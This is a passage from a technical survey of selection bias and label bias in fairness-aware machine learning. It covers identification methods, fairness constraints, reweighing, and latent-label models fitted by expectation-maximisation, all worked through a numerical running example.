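The researchers turned these results into two methods. The first fits a distribution and a boundary together. The second looks for a rotation that maps the data onto themselves as closely as possible. If some rotated points land where there are no data, this suggests that data are missing there, and the method draws the boundary between those points and the data. In simulations, the first method was slightly better on normally distributed data, and the second was clearly better on data with more extreme values.

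Kaltenpoth and Vreeken tested their method on real measurements of three species of Antarctic penguins, after removing the heaviest 20% of each species. Heavier penguins tend to have longer bills and flippers, so the removal also distorted the distribution of bill and flipper length. Their method found almost the same boundary as a classifier that knew which penguins were missing. The researchers could make this comparison because they had imposed the selection themselves.

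The second case is a catalogue of planets outside the solar system. In the catalogue, more distant stars tend to be brighter, although astronomers expect no such link in the universe at large. The method drew a boundary that cuts off dim, distant stars, which fits the idea that telescopes miss planets around them. This result could not be checked because nobody has a list of the missing planets.

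These methods do not help with the running example. Group, label and score each have two values, and any set of shares for the eight combinations is a possible population, so there is no curve from which to infer a missing part.

### Traces of selection in survey answers

Selection can also leave a pattern in how variables vary together. Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, use questionnaire answers that reflect latent variables such as trust. They study how these variables affect each other when the respondents are not a random sample.

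Suppose one latent variable with a variance of 1 affects the answers to four questions with strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, and everything else that affects them is independent. The covariance of two answers, which measures how they vary together, is the product of their strengths. The covariances of questions 1 and 2 with questions 3 and 4 are:

| | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 3 | 4 |
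| Question 2 | 6 | 8 |

The second row is twice the first, so the table has rank 1, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. This is a sign that a single factor links the two pairs of questions.

Suppose instead that four normally distributed variables are independent in the population, and people enter only if a weighted sum of them falls within some range. The selected data no longer follow a normal distribution, and their covariances are hard to write down. But selection acts through a single sum, so the covariance of any two variables is still the product of a constant and one number for each variable, and the table still has rank 1. Dai and colleagues prove a general rule for reading such ranks from a causal graph with selection, assuming linear effects, normal noise and selection on weighted sums.

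They apply this to the one-factor model, in which each latent variable has at least two questions of its own and selection depends only on the latent variables. The ranks then show which latent variables are conditionally independent among the selected people. Standard causal discovery procedures that allow for selection can infer a graph from this information.

In simulations with 5 to 20 latent variables, this method gave graphs closer to the truth than methods that used one question to represent each latent variable. The researchers specified which questions belonged to which latent variable. When they applied the method to the World Values Survey, the graphs for Canada, China and Germany all suggested that people's trust in others may have influenced whether they took part. This is plausible, but there is no record of the people who declined.

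The method recovers a graph but not the share of the population with each characteristic, so it cannot supply importance weights. It also cannot distinguish selection from a latent cause in the two four-variable cases above, because both have the same ranks. It can sometimes distinguish them in more complex graphs, but Dai and colleagues do not have a complete account of when this is possible.

### Restricting the possible populations

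Bareinboim and colleagues proved that recovery is impossible when the label directly affects selection, if every distribution that fits the graph is allowed. Ruling out some of those distributions can make recovery possible. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) proves that we have ruled out enough to find the average effect of a treatment in the whole population if and only if any two remaining populations with different average effects would produce different selected data.

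They assume that no unrecorded variable affects both the treatment and the outcome, and that people of every kind have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. Selection may depend on the features, the treatment and the outcome, and no causal graph is needed. The condition holds in two broad cases:

- Selection is all or nothing, so that some kinds of people always enter and others never do, and the logarithm of the density is a polynomial, as it is for a normal distribution.
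- Everyone's selection probability is above some fixed minimum, and the features and outcomes follow a normal, Laplace, Pareto or log-normal distribution.

In the second case, the tails of the distribution make identification possible. If the minimum selection probability is 5%, selection can change the ratio between two densities by a factor of at most 400. The ratio between two normal densities with different means grows without limit in the tails, so selection can no longer hide the difference at sufficiently extreme values.

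That point can be very far out. Suppose one population has an average outcome of 0 and another has an average of 0.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. Between −4 and 4, the selection probability rises exponentially from 14% to 100% in the first population and falls exponentially from 100% to 14% in the second. Within this range, both samples then follow the same normal curve, centred on 0.25. Only about one person in 16,000 in the first population and one in 4,200 in the second lies outside the range, so an analyst with samples of ordinary size could not tell the two populations apart.

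Qiu and colleagues handle this ambiguity by choosing, among the models that fit, one with selection as weak as possible. In simulations with about 3,000 selected records, their estimates were closer to the true effect than estimates that ignored selection, though they varied more from run to run. They also tested the method on real diabetes and body mass index data from All of Us, an American health research programme, with a simulated outcome and selection. It reduced the bias substantially but did not remove it. The simulated outcome followed one of the distributions that the theory covers, so the method may work less well on real outcomes.

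### Which assumptions can be tested?

Every method combines assumptions that the data can contradict with others that we have to accept on outside knowledge.

| Method | What we can check | What we cannot check from the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow variable | Whether it predicts the label among selected people | Whether it is unrelated to selection given the label, except when the equations have no possible solution |
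| Heckman's model | Whether the extra variable affects selection | Whether the extra variable affects the outcome directly |
| Linear boundary | Whether a cut-off shape fits better than a complete one | The shape of the population beyond the boundary |
| Rank constraints | The ranks of the covariances | In some graphs, whether selection or a latent cause produced them |
| Distribution classes | Whether any allowed combination of population and selection fits the selected data | Whether the true population belongs to the class |

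Shadow variables show how partial the checks can be. In the running example, let a and b be the numbers of people in a0 that each selected positive and each selected negative stands for. The high scorers and the low scorers must each add up to 500:

80a + 100b = 500

20a + 400b = 500

The solution is a = 5 and b = 1, so positives entered with probability 1/5 and all negatives entered. Now suppose the score affects selection, so that only 5% of high-scoring positives enter but everyone else does. The dataset then has 20 positives and 100 negatives with a high score, and 100 positives and 400 negatives with a low one. The equations give a = −75, which is impossible, so we would know the score is not a valid shadow variable.

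A different violation goes undetected because the solution looks reasonable. Suppose the sample includes 40% of high-scoring positives, 10% of low-scoring positives and all negatives. The equations give a = 2.4 and b = 1.2, which imply that a0 has 405 positives instead of 500.

Testing directly whether a candidate shadow variable is related to selection does not help much. A valid shadow variable predicts the label, and the label affects selection, so the variable and selection will usually be related when we cannot hold the label fixed. In Bücker's simulations, valid shadow variables failed this test by a wide margin when they predicted the label well. Picking the candidate with the weakest link to selection therefore tends to favour useless variables, such as months at the current address in the German study.

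A more direct check is to find out the labels of a few people who did not enter. In the last example, 330 people are missing from a0. The equations imply that about 6 in every 20 of them are negative, but all are positive.

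## Can the assumption of a fair true distribution replace unbiased data?

The methods described so far need either data from outside the dataset or an assumption about how selection works. The Fair World Framework of Favier and colleagues instead assumes that the true distribution is fair and that label bias or selection has distorted the data. A good classifier is then one that is accurate on the fair distribution, even if it looks worse on the distorted data.

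They study two versions of fairness:

- Parity: the label is independent of the group, so every group has the same share of positives.
- Equality given features: the label is independent of the group once we know the features. People with the same features have the same chance of being positive, but groups can have different shares of positives if their features differ.

Favier and colleagues call equality given features "We're All Equal", which is confusing because other researchers use that name for parity. The running example satisfies both assumptions, since half of the members and 80% of the high scorers in each group are positive.

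### Testing the assumptions against the data

A fairness assumption and a type of bias together sometimes have consequences we can check in the dataset. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with two invented datasets about men and women with different degrees. The table shows how many people have a positive label, which might mean, for example, that an employer hired them.

| Degree | Dataset 1, men | Dataset 1, women | Dataset 2, men | Dataset 2, women |
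|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |

There are four combinations of assumption and bias. As before, the bias depends only on the true label and the group.

| Assumption | Bias | What must hold in the data | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
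|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Label bias | One true share of positives fits both groups | Ruled out | Possible |
| Parity | Selection | Nothing | Possible | Possible |
| Equality given features | Label bias | The groups' shares lie on a straight line | Possible | Ruled out |
| Equality given features | Selection | The groups' odds differ by a constant factor | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The first step in showing that parity and label bias cannot explain dataset 1 is to check the men's labels. If the process had relabelled some positive men as negative, it would have done so at every level of education, and some men with doctorates would have negative labels, but none do. If it had relabelled some negative men as positive, some men with bachelor's degrees would have positive labels, but none do. So the men's labels are all correct, and 71% of men (45 of 63) are truly positive.

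No woman with a bachelor's degree has a positive label, so the process did not change women's negative labels to positive either. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have positive labels, so at least two thirds of the truly positive women kept their positive labels. Since 10 women have positive labels, at most 15 of the 37 women are truly positive, or 41%, which is too far below 71% for parity to hold.

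In general, suppose that true positives are more likely than true negatives to have a positive label. A group's true share of positives then has these limits:

lowest possible share = 1 − (group's share of negative labels) / (highest share of negative labels at any value of the features)

highest possible share = (group's share of positive labels) / (highest share of positive labels at any value of the features)

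In dataset 2, the limits are 33% and 83% for men and 17% and 67% for women. Any common share between 33% and 67% would fit, so the test does not determine which one is right.

The test is also fragile. If each group contains some people whose label is certain to be positive and others whose label is certain to be negative, the lowest and highest shares coincide, and parity is possible only if the recorded shares are already equal. Any large dataset with many features probably contains such people. Favier and colleagues admit that this condition is unrealistically strict and needs relaxing before it can be used on real data.

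Under equality given features, men and women with the same degree have the same true share of positives. Label bias makes each group's recorded share a linear function of its true share, so the men's and women's recorded shares must also be linearly related. In dataset 1, the women's recorded share is always two thirds of the men's, as if the process had relabelled a third of the positive women as negative. In dataset 2, men with master's degrees and men with doctorates have the same recorded share, so their true shares must be equal. The women's recorded shares should then be equal too, but they are one third and two thirds.

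Selection multiplies a group's odds by r at every value of the features, so if the true distribution satisfies equality given features, the men's odds must be a constant multiple of the women's. Dataset 2 fails this condition because the men's odds equal the women's for bachelor's degrees and doctorates but are four times as high for master's degrees. Dataset 1 also fails, since its men have odds of 3 with a master's degree and infinite odds with a doctorate, while the women have odds of 1 and 2. Favier and colleagues also constructed a dataset that meets the condition, with men's odds 1.5 times the women's throughout.

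They suggest using these two rules to diagnose the bias. We could train a model, change the group recorded for each person, and compare the two predictions. A straight-line relationship between the probabilities would point to label bias, and a constant factor between the odds would point to selection. The test needs features with several values, because a straight line passes through any two points. The running example has only two scores, so it could not rule out label bias.

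### What parity tells us about selection

No dataset that contains positives and negatives from both groups can refute the combination of parity and selection. The observed odds of a positive label in each group are r times the true odds. Under parity the true odds are the same in both groups, so they cancel when we divide:

r(a1) / r(a0) = (observed odds in a1) / (observed odds in a0)

Favier and colleagues prove that every pair of r values with this ratio could have produced the data. In the running example, the observed odds are 1 in a1 and 0.2 in a0, so r is five times as large in a1. The table shows three such pairs.

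| r in a0 | r in a1 | True share of positives in both groups | True share positive among high scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

Assuming parity therefore determines how to treat the groups relative to each other, but not how common positives are. In the first two rows, the best classifier accepts high scorers from both groups. In the last row, which is the alternative population from earlier, the best classifier rejects everyone. As before, we could tell which row is right if we knew either that selection did not distort a1 or what the overall share of positives is.

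### Why enforcing parity overshoots

One way to use the parity assumption is to require a classifier to give both groups the same rate of positive predictions on the training data. The correct classifier meets this requirement under label bias, which doesn't change anyone's features, but not under selection.

Consider a correct model for the running example, which gives high scorers a probability of 0.80 and low scorers 0.20. Its average prediction is 0.68 for positives, who mostly have high scores, and 0.32 for negatives. In the population, half of a0 is positive, so the average prediction for a0 is 0.50. In the sample, only a sixth of a0 is positive, and the average is

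1/6 × 0.68 + 5/6 × 0.32 = 0.38

The average for a1 is still 0.50, so a model that is exactly right about everybody shows a gap of 0.12 on the selected data. Favier and colleagues prove that such a model shows a gap whenever selection makes positives rarer in one group but not in the other, unless the features carry no information about the label.

Forcing the gap to zero moves the model away from the truth. For example, doubling the odds for everyone in a0 raises that group's average to 0.50 in the biased data, but it gives high scorers 0.89 and low scorers 0.33. In the whole population, the model would then predict an average of 0.61 for a0 and 0.50 for a1, although the two groups are the same.

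A yes-or-no classifier has the same problem. The correct rule accepts the 180 high scorers in the a0 sample, who make up 30% of it, and half of the a1 sample. Among rules that accept the same share of both groups in the sample, the most accurate accepts half of each, so it also accepts 120 of the 420 low scorers in a0. In the population, this rule accepts 64% of a0 and is 71% accurate on that group, compared with 50% for the uncorrected classifier and 80% for the correct one.

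### Reweighing

Another way to use parity is to change the data before training. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed reweighing, which weights the records so that group and label become independent while the size of each group and the overall share of positives stay the same. Each record's weight is the number of records with its group and label that we would expect under independence, divided by the actual number.

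| Records | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a0, positive | 100 | 225 | 2.25 |
| a0, negative | 500 | 375 | 0.75 |
| a1, positive | 500 | 375 | 0.75 |
| a1, negative | 500 | 625 | 1.25 |

For example, of the 1,600 records, 600 are from a0 and 600 are positive, so we would expect 600 × 600 / 1,600 = 225 positives from a0.

After weighting, the high scorers in a0 count as 180 positives and 75 negatives, and those in a1 count as 300 positives and 125 negatives, so the odds of a positive label are 2.4 in both groups. For low scorers, the odds are 0.15 in each. A classifier trained on the weighted records correctly accepts high scorers and rejects low scorers.

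The probabilities are still wrong, because the true odds are 4 and 0.25. Reweighing keeps the sample's share of positives at 37.5%, but the true share is 50%. Favier and colleagues show that the weights exactly reverse selection only if these two shares are equal. The error affects both groups in the same way, but it can change decisions. If a0 were 20 times as large as a1, the weighted odds for high scorers would be 0.95, and the classifier would reject everyone in both groups.

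If we know that selection left a1 intact, parity gives r = 0.2 for a0, and the odds correction described earlier recovers the true odds of 4.

### Constraints that survive the bias

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, worked out which fairness constraints recover the Bayes classifier of the true distribution. For each constraint, they consider the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the biased data while satisfying the constraint on that same data.

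The analysis assumes that before any bias, the Bayes classifier accepts the same share of both groups and is wrong about every person with the same probability e. This implies parity. Bias then affects only the disadvantaged group. It keeps a fraction of the positives and a fraction of the negatives, and relabels some of the positives it keeps as negative.

Their main result concerns equal opportunity, which requires a classifier to accept the same share of positives in every group. Unlike demographic parity, it does not depend on how many negatives the classifier accepts. As shown earlier, the correct rule accepts 80% of positives in both a0 and a1, even in the sample. The table compares four rules on the running example's sample.

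| Rule | Mistakes in a0 | Mistakes in a1 | Total | Equal opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only high scorers in a1 | 100 | 200 | 300 | No |
| Accept high scorers in both groups | 120 | 200 | 320 | Yes |
| Reject everyone | 100 | 500 | 600 | Yes |
| Accept everyone | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | Yes |

Without a constraint, the classifier rejects all of a0. With the constraint, rejecting a0 means rejecting a1 too, which adds far too much error, so training selects the correct rule.

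Blum and Stangl prove that the correct rule wins whenever two quantities are positive:

(1 − b)(1 − 2e) + b[(1 − e) × k₁ × (1 − 2v) − e × k₀]

(1 − b)(1 − 2e) + b[(1 − e) × k₀ − e × k₁ × (1 − 2v)]

Here b is the disadvantaged group's share of the population, k₁ and k₀ are the selection probabilities of its positives and negatives, and v is the fraction of its selected positives that the process relabels. The first quantity compares the correct rule with rejecting everyone, and the second compares it with accepting everyone. In the running example, b is 0.5, e is 0.2, k₁ is 0.2, k₀ is 1 and v is 0, so the two quantities are 0.28 and 0.68.

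The method uses the undistorted group as a reference, so it works best when that group is large. If the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and e is below one third, the method selects the correct rule for any amount of bias in the model.

Label bias is harder to overcome than selection. In the running example, equal opportunity works no matter how few of a0's positives enter the data. But if the process keeps everyone and relabels 80% of a0's positives as negative, the first quantity is −0.04. The correct rule then makes 640 mistakes on the data, while rejecting everyone makes 600, so the constrained classifier rejects both groups. It would find the correct rule if a0 were less than about 47% of the population or if the process relabelled fewer than 75% of a0's positives.

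The next table gives Blum and Stangl's conclusions about other methods. Equalized odds requires a classifier to accept the same share of positives in every group and the same share of negatives. Blum and Stangl's version of reweighting increases the weight of a0's positives until the group's weighted share of positives matches a1's.

| Method | Selection only | Label bias only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
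| Equal opportunity | Yes, within the limits above | Yes, within the limits above | Yes, within the limits above |
| Equalized odds | Yes, within the limits above | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |

Equalized odds fails under label bias because the relabelled positives in a0 look like negatives with high scores, so the correct rule seems to accept too many negatives there. Reweighting fails when two distortions cancel and leave the share of positive labels unchanged. Suppose a quarter of a group is positive, and the process drops two thirds of the negatives and relabels half of the positives. A quarter of the remaining records still have a positive label, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the people the classifier should accept now have negative labels, so even a classifier that would be perfect on unbiased data looks no more accurate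 than one that rejects the whole group.

The conclusion about demographic parity seems wrong when label bias is the only bias. When no records are missing, the correct rule accepts half of each group in the data, so it satisfies demographic parity. A later theorem confirms that this rule can be recovered, within limits that in the running example are the same as those for equal opportunity.

That theorem comes from *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023). The paper also gives a condition for recovery with demographic parity under selection, but it does not seem to hold as stated. The running example meets the condition, but the correct rule accepts 30% of a0's records and 50% of a1's, which violates demographic parity.

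Their results on equal opportunity are more useful. They prove that Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient, and that the conditions are still sufficient when some people's labels are harder to predict than others', as long as the difficulty never exceeds the limit e. For distributions without such a limit, they consider a classifier that may decline to decide uncertain cases. If the best such classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, and the same two conditions hold, training on biased data with the equal opportunity constraint gives the same answers on those cases.

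The theorems also cover learning algorithms that can choose only from a restricted set of classifiers, such as straight lines. In this case, the best classifier in the set must stay the best when the probabilities change slightly, and positives and negatives must have similar selection probabilities. If the classifier stays the best under changes of up to 5%, the two selection probabilities can differ by at most 5%. The selection in the running example is far too uneven for this guarantee to apply. All of these theorems also assume unlimited data.

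### Simulations

Fairness constraints tend to lower a classifier's measured accuracy, so researchers often describe a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In the running example, the trade-off appears only because rejecting all of a0 is more accurate than the correct rule on the biased sample.

In 2019, Wick, Panda and Tristan, in *Unlocking Fairness*, studied this effect by simulating data with both true and biased labels. They compared six systems:

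- an ordinary classifier trained on biased data
- the same classifier trained on unbiased labels, as an ideal
- random guesses that follow the biased distribution of labels
- a classifier trained after reweighing
- a classifier with a penalty for unequal average predictions between groups in the training data
- a classifier with the same penalty, but computed on a separate set of unlabelled, unselected data

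With added label bias, the fair classifiers predicted the true labels better than the ordinary classifier did, and their advantage grew as the bias increased. They sometimes looked worse when scored against the biased labels.

A further experiment fixed label bias at 20% and made positives from the protected group increasingly rare in the training data. The ordinary classifier became unfair to the protected group. Reweighing and the penalty on training data overcompensated and became unfair to the other group, and accuracy fell. The system with the penalty on unlabelled data stayed fair and accurate at every level of selection.

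The results for the two penalties match the overshoot in the running example. The correct rule accepts half of each group in the population, so a parity constraint measured on an unselected list of people does not push the classifier away from that rule. The result for reweighing is harder to explain, since reweighing suits selection bias in theory. The reason may be the label bias in the same data, which reweighing does not undo.

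The unlabelled data must come from the true distribution, which a NeurIPS reviewer of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019) called a critical limitation. Anyone who has such data may also be able to estimate r directly, without assuming parity, by using the score as a shadow variable.

Wick and colleagues acknowledge that their argument can look circular, because they assume that the truth is fair and then find that fairness helps. They answer that the improvement was not guaranteed, since random guessing is fair but not accurate.

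They also tested what happens when parity is false, using COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in one Florida county. They treated the records of who reoffended as the truth, although the rates differ between groups, and then added label bias. Fairness constraints reduced accuracy when the added bias was low but increased it when the bias was high, probably because the added bias had become larger than the real difference between the groups.

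Favier and colleagues ran a simulation with parity as the only fairness assumption. They generated the group and the label independently, generated the features from both, and added increasing amounts of label bias or selection. They trained five systems on the biased data and tested them on the fair data, averaging over ten runs. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a classifier alongside a second model that predicts the group from the classifier's predictions, worked best under label bias. Under selection it harmed one of the groups, as we would expect from the overshoot.

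Reweighing performed worse than expected under selection bias, which it should correct. Favier and colleagues have no firm explanation, but they suspect that their classifier, a random forest (a collection of decision trees), responds less to weights than other models do. The failure to recover the share of positives may also have contributed.

### Real data with fair and biased labels

Simulated data follow the rules that researchers build into them, so Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, collected two labels for real students. The first is whether a student passed an exam. They treat it as fair because every student had the chance to show their ability, whereas a rejected job applicant never gets to show how they would have performed. The second label comes from experiment participants who predicted the students' grades from limited information. Lenders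 and Calders expected stereotypes about lazy or immature boys to influence the predictions, and a pilot study confirmed a bias against male students.

A researcher can train a classifier on the participants' predictions and test it on the exam results. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023) reports that some corrections that do well in the usual tests, which use biased labels for both training and testing, do less well when tested on the fair labels. The evidence is limited to one dataset, in which the bias runs against men. All the students remain in the dataset, so it does not test corrections for selection. The exam results may also reflect unequal schooling, in which case they are fairer than the predictions but not fully fair.

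In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) took real datasets with little difference between groups, treated them as fair, and added label bias or one of three kinds of selection bias. They found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when they tested on the undistorted data. How well a correction worked depended on the type of bias, as the theory predicts, but also on the strength of the bias and other features of the dataset.

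Their label bias is more realistic than random flips in one respect. Following a model from *Bias on demand* (2023), they subtract a penalty from the disadvantaged group's numerical scores, such as exam grades, add noise, and then apply the pass mark. This mostly changes the labels of people who would have passed narrowly. The chance of a wrong label therefore depends on how close a person is to the pass mark, but Favier and colleagues' theorems assume that it depends only on the true label and the group.

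### Is a fair distribution a fact or a value judgement?

Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian raised a more basic problem in a 2016 paper on the (im)possibility of fairness. They distinguish the qualities that a decision should depend on, such as ability, from the records of those qualities, such as exam results. Nobody observes the qualities directly, so a person who trusts the records and a person who believes that the groups have equal underlying qualities will choose different methods, and the choice reflects their values. The theorem on parity and selection shows that someone who believes in parity can attribute any observed difference between the groups to selection.

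In a related criticism, *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) argues that researchers studying the trade-off state their mathematical assumptions but not their moral ones. These moral assumptions include that accuracy and fairness are opposed and that mathematical equality is an adequate model of fairness. The Fair World Framework rejects the assumption that accuracy and fairness are opposed, but it still relies on mathematical equality as a model of fairness.

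One reply is that using the data as they are also involves an assumption. Wick and colleagues point out that researchers often cite label bias as a reason to build a fair classifier and then test it as if the labels were correct. Favier and colleagues add that it is easier to judge assumptions about how bias arose, and about what a fair population would look like, than to choose among dozens of abstract fairness measures. Both replies make the value judgement explicit, but neither shows that a particular judgement is right. Wick and colleagues accept this and tell practitioners to reject the paper's conclusions wherever its assumptions do not apply.

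Evidence can sometimes support parity as a factual claim. Blum and Stangl mention that for some crimes, arrest rates differ greatly between groups while the rates of committing the crime are similar. Parity in the true distribution is then an estimate from outside data, much like the share of positives in a0 that came from the survey earlier.

Much of the disagreement arises because the "true distribution" can mean that of the actual population or that of a population without past injustice. Suppose the label records whether a person can do a certain job today, and unequal schooling means that 40% of a0 can do it, compared with 50% of a1. Parity is false of this population, though it might hold in a just world. If 20% of a0's positives enter the dataset as before, and we assume parity and that selection left a1 intact, we estimate r as 0.13 instead of 0.2. The corrected model then gives high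 scorers in a0 a probability of 0.80, when the real share is 0.73.

That error would not change any decisions at a threshold of 0.5. But if only 15% of a0 could do the job, the real share among high scorers would be 0.41, below the threshold, and the model would still predict 0.80 and accept them. An employer might choose to accept these candidates anyway, for instance to offer them training, but that would be a decision about fairness, not a better prediction of who can do the job now.

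The choice of target population also matters, because parity among adults may not hold among applicants, for example if the strongest candidates from one group tend to apply elsewhere.

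## How are models with a hidden unbiased label learned?

Fairness constraints and reweighing use parity to adjust a classifier or its training data. Parity can also be an assumption in a full model of how the data arose. In such a model, the true label is a latent variable, and an algorithm estimates the true labels and the bias together. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2021) builds a model of this kind for label bias.

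Let Ỹ be the recorded label and Y the true one, which nobody recorded. The model has three assumptions:

- Y is independent of the group A, which is parity.
- Ỹ depends only on Y and A.
- The features X may depend on Y and A in any way.

Together they give

P(a, x, y, ỹ) = P(a) × P(y) × P(x | y, a) × P(ỹ | y, a)

The data give only the sum of this over the two values of y. Once an algorithm has estimated the four factors, the classifier predicts Y instead of Ỹ.

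The assumption about Ỹ gives the latent label its meaning by requiring Y to account for the whole link between features and recorded labels within a group. If the features could also affect the recorded label directly, a coin flip for each person could serve as Y and the model would still fit the data perfectly. The assumption fails if officials misjudge borderline cases more often than clear ones.

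A simpler alternative is to force the recorded label to be independent of the group. Choi and colleagues prove that a model with a latent label never fits the data worse than this alternative, because it can always set Y equal to Ỹ. The latent-label model fits strictly better whenever the recorded labels violate parity.

### Expectation-maximisation

Expectation-maximisation (EM) learns the factors without knowing the true labels by alternating between two calculations. It uses the current factors to work out how likely each person is to be truly positive, then uses those probabilities in place of the true labels to re-estimate every factor by counting.

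Take the earlier example of label bias, in which the process relabels 80% of the positives in a0 as negative and leaves a1 alone. EM then proceeds as follows:

1. **Start with a guess.** Suppose that half of each group is positive, that 70% of positives and 30% of negatives have a high score, and that 90% of recorded labels are right.
2. **Estimate the latent labels (E-step).** For a high scorer with a negative record, the odds of being truly positive are (0.5/0.5) × (0.7/0.3) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.26, a probability of 0.21.
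3. **Refit the model (M-step).** Treat each such person as 0.21 of a positive and 0.79 of a negative, and estimate the factors by counting.
4. **Repeat** until the fit stops improving.

The table shows the first E-step for a0.

| Records in a0 | Number | Probability of being truly positive | Expected positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score, recorded positive | 80 | 0.95 | 76 |
| High score, recorded negative | 420 | 0.21 | 86 |
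| Low score, recorded positive | 20 | 0.79 | 16 |
| Low score, recorded negative | 480 | 0.05 | 22 |

This gives about 200 positives in a0, and the same calculation gives 500 in a1. Parity requires both groups to have the same share of positives, so the M-step sets that share to 700/2,000 = 35%. It also estimates that 46% of the positives in a0 are recorded as positive, compared with 92% in a1, even though the starting guess was the same for both groups.

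A second round raises the common share to 38%. The model's probability that a high scorer in a0 is truly positive rises from 0.51 after the first round to 0.56 after the second. The true value is 0.80, and the recorded labels give 0.16.

EM never makes the fit worse from one round to the next. Depending on where it starts, though, it can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

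### What probabilistic circuits add

A small table can hold P(x | y, a) for two scores, but with 13 features it would need a row for every combination, most of which never occur in the data. In an earlier latent-label model from 2010, Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer handled this with naive Bayes.

Naive Bayes treats the features as independent given the label, so it double-counts the evidence from related ones. In the running example, a high score multiplies the odds of being positive by 4. If a second test always gives the same result as the first, it adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 4 again. The odds become 16 instead of 4, and the probability becomes 0.94 instead of 0.80.

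Choi and colleagues instead use a probabilistic circuit, a network that computes probabilities. Its leaves are distributions of single variables. Product nodes multiply distributions of separate sets of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions over the same variables. Because of these two rules, one pass through the network gives the exact probability of any partial record in time proportional to the network's size, which general Bayesian networks don't guarantee.

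The top of the circuit is fixed and has four branches, one for each combination of group and true label. Each branch multiplies a part for the recorded label by a part for the features. The branch weights are products of P(a) and P(y), which enforces parity. The Strudel algorithm learns the parts for the features. It starts from a tree of dependencies and repeatedly splits the circuit where many records pass through and the variables are strongly related.

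EM is also simple in a circuit. With complete data, the best weight for a connection is the share of records that pass through it. With a latent label, each record is split across several branches in fractions, such as 0.21 and 0.79 above, and the new weight is the connection's share of these expected flows. Missing feature values need no separate treatment.

Choi and colleagues also want a good fit because a poor model can give a false guarantee of fairness. In their example, a classifier's average prediction is 0.65 for one group and 0.52 for the other. A model that wrongly treats the feature as unrelated to the group gives 0.55 for both, so the classifier looks fair. On Adult, the circuit's average log-likelihood on test data was −5.96, against −6.52 for the latent naive Bayes model, so the circuit gave a typical record about 1.7 times the probability that naive Bayes did.

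### Three quantities stay free

A good fit doesn't guarantee the right answer. Suppose the features take k values. In each group, the data give the share of each of the 2k combinations of features and recorded label. These shares sum to 1, so each group supplies 2k − 1 independent numbers, and two groups supply 4k − 2.

The unknowns are the share of positives (1), the chance of a positive record for each true label in each group (4), and the distribution of the features for each true label in each group (4 × (k − 1)). They add up to 4k + 1, which is three more than the data can determine, however many values the features have and however many records we collect.

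The table shows two models that reproduce all 2,000 records in the example exactly.

| Quantity | True model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives in both groups | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Positives with a positive record, a0 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Positives with a positive record, a1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negatives with a positive record, a0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negatives with a positive record, a1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Share positive among high scorers, a0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
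| Share positive among high scorers, a1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Both models lead to the same decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Any model that fits perfectly, and in which positives are more likely than negatives to have a positive record, gives high scorers in a0 a probability between 0.60 and 1 of being positive, and low scorers at most 0.25. Parity makes this possible because it requires both groups to have the same share of positives, and a1's records limit that share to between 37.5% and 62.5%.

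Less informative features loosen these limits. If 60% of positives and 40% of negatives had a high score, models that fit the data perfectly could give high scorers in a0 any value from 0.20 to 1, so the data would no longer determine whether to accept those high scorers.

Another problem is that the names of the latent label's two values can be swapped. If we call every latent positive a negative and adjust the other parameters to match, the fit doesn't change, but every prediction reverses. When exactly half of the population is positive, we can even swap the names in one group alone without violating parity.

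### Starting from the recorded labels

Choi and colleagues deal with this by starting EM from the assumption that the latent label equals the recorded one. EM can't move away from a starting probability of exactly zero for wrong records, because the E-step then finds none and the M-step sets the probability to zero again. The starting probabilities therefore have to be slightly softer than 0 and 1, such as the 90% used above.

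They tested the method, FairPC, on synthetic data with 10 to 30 features. Half of the simulated people had a positive true label, and 30% belonged to a minority group. The table shows how the simulation produced the recorded labels.

| True label | Positive record, minority | Positive record, majority |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80% | 90% |
| Negative | 10% | 40% |

The recorded labels therefore matched the true ones for 78% of people. They favoured the majority, with 65% of its records positive against 45% of the minority's. FairPC was about 17 percentage points more accurate on the true labels than a logistic regression with a fairness constraint. The logistic regression learned directly from the recorded labels, while FairPC modelled how they differed from the true ones. The simulated data also followed that model exactly, which real data may not do.

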